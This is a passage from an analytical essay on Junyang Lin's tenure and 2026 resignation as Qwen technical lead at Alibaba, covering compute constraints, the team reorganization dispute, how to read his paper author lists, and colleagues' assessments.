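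Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much, and that American companies put a large part of theirs into research on the next generation of models. Qwen used most of its computing power to deliver existing models, which makes the gap in research larger than the gap in hardware. Suppose an American lab has ten times Qwen's computing power and uses half of it for new research, while Qwen has a fifth of its own left after delivery. The American lab then has 25 times as much for research. These shares are invented, but similar ones would also make the research gap larger.

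The load from users probably grew soon afterwards. Pan and Chen (2026) report in *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* that the Qwen app went from 31 million monthly users in January to 203 million in February.

The other reason was attitudes to risk. Lin said that wealthy Americans had kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and that wealthy people in China preferred safe things. He thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming bolder.

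He also saw a possible advantage in having few GPUs, because it forces a lab to fit its algorithms closely to its hardware, which a lab with plenty has little reason to do. In 2021, when Lin was working on large models, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be Transformers, and still multimodal, in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The answer to both questions turned out to be yes, and he regretted not pushing the designers harder. In November 2026 TechNode reported that Alibaba was using its own chips to train the next Qwen model, so the company did get another chance, although using its own chips doesn't mean it designed the chip and the model together.

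Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, was more hopeful on the same panel. He called the probability quite high, because Chinese companies quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it. But he named much the same obstacles as Lin, including chip production and a preference for safe problems. Fast copying can keep a company close behind the leader, but the company has to find the next method first if it is to lead. Lin, who answered after Yao, said that Qwen had little computing power left for that kind of research.

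Lin guessed the figure on stage, without calculating it. It still deserves some weight because he was running one of the labs in question and had no obvious reason to sound pessimistic about it.

### One team or several

In early 2026 Tongyi Lab planned to divide the Qwen team. Until then, Qwen had its own people for pretraining, post-training and infrastructure (the software and machines on which models train and run), and it worked on text, images, sound and code under one technical lead. Under the plan, which left Lin with less to manage, pretraining, post-training, visual understanding and image generation would become separate units and join other teams in the lab, including those behind Wan and the Bailing speech models. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), an English account based on reports by the Chinese outlets 36Kr and LatePost, describes this as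 a move from a vertical to a horizontal structure.

Lin had spent the previous year pushing the other way. He wanted the people responsible for pretraining, post-training and infrastructure to work more closely together, and he tried to do the same for those working on language, images, video and code. From mid-2025 the team built its own infrastructure group to do work that a shared Alibaba Cloud platform had mostly done. The Qwen team also proposed merging with the Wan team and, when that failed, developed Qwen-Image itself.

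The Qwen research of 2025 gives good technical support to Lin's position. The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. In an extreme example, Qwen2.5-Math improved even when it was trained with random rewards, partly because of behaviors it already had. A post-training team that knows little about the pretraining data could easily mistake such a gain for the effect of its own method.

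Infrastructure is just as hard to separate. For example, the stronger form of Routing Replay requires changes to both the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them. If those programs belong to different departments, researchers whose training run collapses may have to wait for another department to fix it.

Mixing different kinds of data raises a similar problem. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5 were both trained on mixed data from early in pretraining, and a vision team can't contribute much to that if it receives the language model only after pretraining.

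Lin extended the argument in the essay he published after leaving, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. According to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*, he wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning had begun as a light addition to fine-tuning and become a large engineering problem. For agents, he expected the advantage to come from better training environments and from closer integration of training with the systems that run the model. A coding agent in training, for example, has to run a program's tests and wait for the result. If the tests take ten minutes, the GPUs may stand idle for that time unless someone has designed the two systems together. The engineering problem is real, though Lin may also have been defending his side of the dispute, since the essay appeared soon after it.

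Executives gave organizational reasons for the split in their reported remarks, but there is also a technical case for it. The Qwen team was developing image generation, speech and robot control, and Tongyi Lab had other teams for all three. Having two teams train similar models wastes GPUs when they are scarce. A single post-training unit could also apply a new method to every kind of model, so each team wouldn't have to learn it separately. Work on different problems also sometimes goes better apart, as Lin had concluded when his team split Qwen3 in July 2025.

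Geopolitechs reports that ByteDance organized its main Doubao models by stages of training, while Tencent had become more integrated, with Yao in charge of both model training and infrastructure. Size may matter, because a group of 2,000 can staff each specialist unit and still have people to coordinate them, while a core team of about 100 has less to gain from dividing. On the technical evidence, Lin's case was stronger for research on new models, and Alibaba's was stronger on cost, especially for images and speech.

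The two sides agreed in part. Lin had wanted to merge Qwen with the Wan team, and the lab's plan would have merged Qwen's image generation with Wan. They disagreed about whether one technical lead should keep control of the whole process.

At the meeting on 4 March, executives told staff that Alibaba was not cutting Qwen back, that the changes would bring in more people and resources, and that internal politics had played no part. Jiang Fang, the head of personnel, acknowledged that the company had communicated the plan badly. The next day, a letter to staff announced a task force for developing foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on. Three executives would coordinate it and draw on resources from the whole company, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). These statements are compatible with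 the other accounts, because Alibaba could spend more on Qwen models and still reduce Lin's part in running them.

### The resignation

Lin submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X shortly after midnight, Beijing time: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He gave no reason. Yu Bowen, who led post-training and was a corresponding author of the GSPO paper, left the same day. Hui Binyuan, who led the work on code, had gone to Meta in January. Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure in the letter of 5 March, and Caixin's digest gives 7 March as his last day.

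Accounts of why Lin resigned differ, and nearly all rely on unnamed sources. LatePost linked the resignation to the planned reorganization. Willison suggested, without confirmation, that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen. The researcher was Zhou Hao, but 36Kr reported that Alibaba had not yet settled his role. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cites a source who blamed Alibaba's practice of having several teams compete on the same project. In this account, Lin had already been competing with Steven Hoi, another senior scientist in the lab, and Zhou Hao was about to become another rival. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* adds fights over resources and pressure to make money. All of these could have contributed. The reorganization has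 the best support, since most of the accounts mention it and Alibaba's executives discussed it with staff.

Osawa reports in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* that Alibaba later appointed Liu Dayiheng, who had led Qwen's reinforcement learning, to head its language models. In August Lin announced Pragmatik Labs, which plans to build agents for the digital and physical worlds, according to Cheng Yu's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

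### Reading the author lists

The papers' author lists are the most complete record of Lin's part in the research, but they are easy to misread. Lin's dblp page has 208 entries, but many papers appear twice, first as a preprint and again when a conference publishes them, sometimes under a new title. *OpenDevin*, for example, became *OpenHands*.

Three early entries probably belong to other people named Junyang Lin. Two are about retrieving 3D models from depth images, and the third is about using radar to track writing in the air. None is related to language or to the rest of Lin's work. Without the repeats and these three, about 150 works remain. The correction matters most for first authorship, because Lin's name comes first on 17 entries, but these represent only nine of his works.

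All nine have preprints, so the preprints alone give a cleaner count:

| Period | Preprints | Lin first | Lin last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| January 2023 to August 2024 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024 to January 2026 | 95 | 0 | 50 |

Lin's five early first-author papers date from his time as a student. The other four are InterBERT, M6, M6-10T and the text-recognition paper of December 2022. He shares equal credit on the first three, and also on KOBE and M6-T, where someone else is listed first. The author lists from this period are good evidence that he did much of the research himself, with a few regular colleagues such as An Yang.

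The middle of the table, from the start of 2023 to August 2024, is the hardest to interpret. The team built the first two generations of Qwen in that period, and Lin was neither first nor last author on any preprint. He was clearly a senior member of the team, but the author lists show little of what he did.

Then the pattern changed abruptly at about the time Lin became technical lead. Over the next 17 months his name appeared on a new preprint every five or six days on average. Nobody running a team could do a substantial share of the experiments for that many papers. He is the last author on just over half of them, probably as head of the group. Someone in that role may suggest the problem, find computing time, criticize drafts or simply approve the work, and how much they contribute can vary a great deal from paper to paper.

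The GSPO and gated-attention papers list Lin last, just after Zhou Jingren, his superior. Last place therefore evidently didn't go to the most senior executive, and it probably marked the technical lead. Lin was a corresponding author on the gated-attention paper and the one about balancing experts, but not on GSPO. That may mean he was more closely involved in the first two, but it is weak evidence, because a corresponding author's only certain duty is to answer questions about the paper.

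Being the last author doesn't always indicate seniority, either. Lin was listed last on three preprints in 2018 and 2019, when he was a student or a new employee, and one of those had only two authors.

The main Qwen reports matter most to Lin's reputation, but their author lists are the least informative about his share of the work. The first report sorts 48 names by family name, which puts Lin 14th. The reports on Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 sort by given name. Lin is 26th in the Qwen3 list, directly after Zhou Jingren, because "Jingren" precedes "Junyang". An Yang comes first in all three for the same reason, although a reader who sees the work cited as "Yang et al." might take Yang for the main author. The lists show that Lin contributed but not how much, since someone who designed the training method and someone who cleaned one small data set would be listed in the same way.

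These lists also make the count of last authorships slightly misleading. Of the 45 recent preprints on which Lin is not the last author, seven are Qwen reports with alphabetical or mostly alphabetical lists, where his name was very unlikely to come last however much he contributed.

### What colleagues said

People who worked with Lin praised him mainly as a leader. More than one member of the team told 36Kr that his leadership was a central reason for Qwen's progress with fewer resources than its competitors. Geopolitechs cites people close to Lin as saying he told the leaders of smaller teams that their most important job was to hire people better than themselves. He also thought leaders should keep their egos small and not imagine they could do everything. This fits the author lists, where someone else always comes first after 2022.

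Lin pushed for the team to have its own infrastructure group, and he told the January conference that he had looked into Qwen's poor Korean after a complaint and found it simple to fix. These accounts show that he dealt with individual faults as well as general plans, but they come from Lin himself or from anonymous colleagues. Nobody quoted in them credits him with inventing a specific method such as GSPO or the attention gate.

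The the timing of the praise is also a reason to give it somewhat less weight. Colleagues spoke within days of a popular leader's exit, during an argument with management, and had a reason to stress what Alibaba was losing. A ByteDance executive called Lin "at least a USD 100 million talent", which is an opinion about the job market and gives no detail about his research. One departing colleague wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people", which credits the whole team.

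Qwen's releases after Lin left are a rough test of how much it depended on him. An investor told 36Kr that Qwen could fall behind by at least six months to a year if the departing group really left. Yet Alibaba described Qwen3.5-Omni a month after Lin's exit and released the highly ranked Qwen3.8-Max in August. These releases show that by 2026 the team could build strong models without him, as one would expect if he had followed his own advice about hiring. They don't show that his leadership was unimportant, because some of the work must have started under him, and many of the people he had worked with stayed, including Liu.
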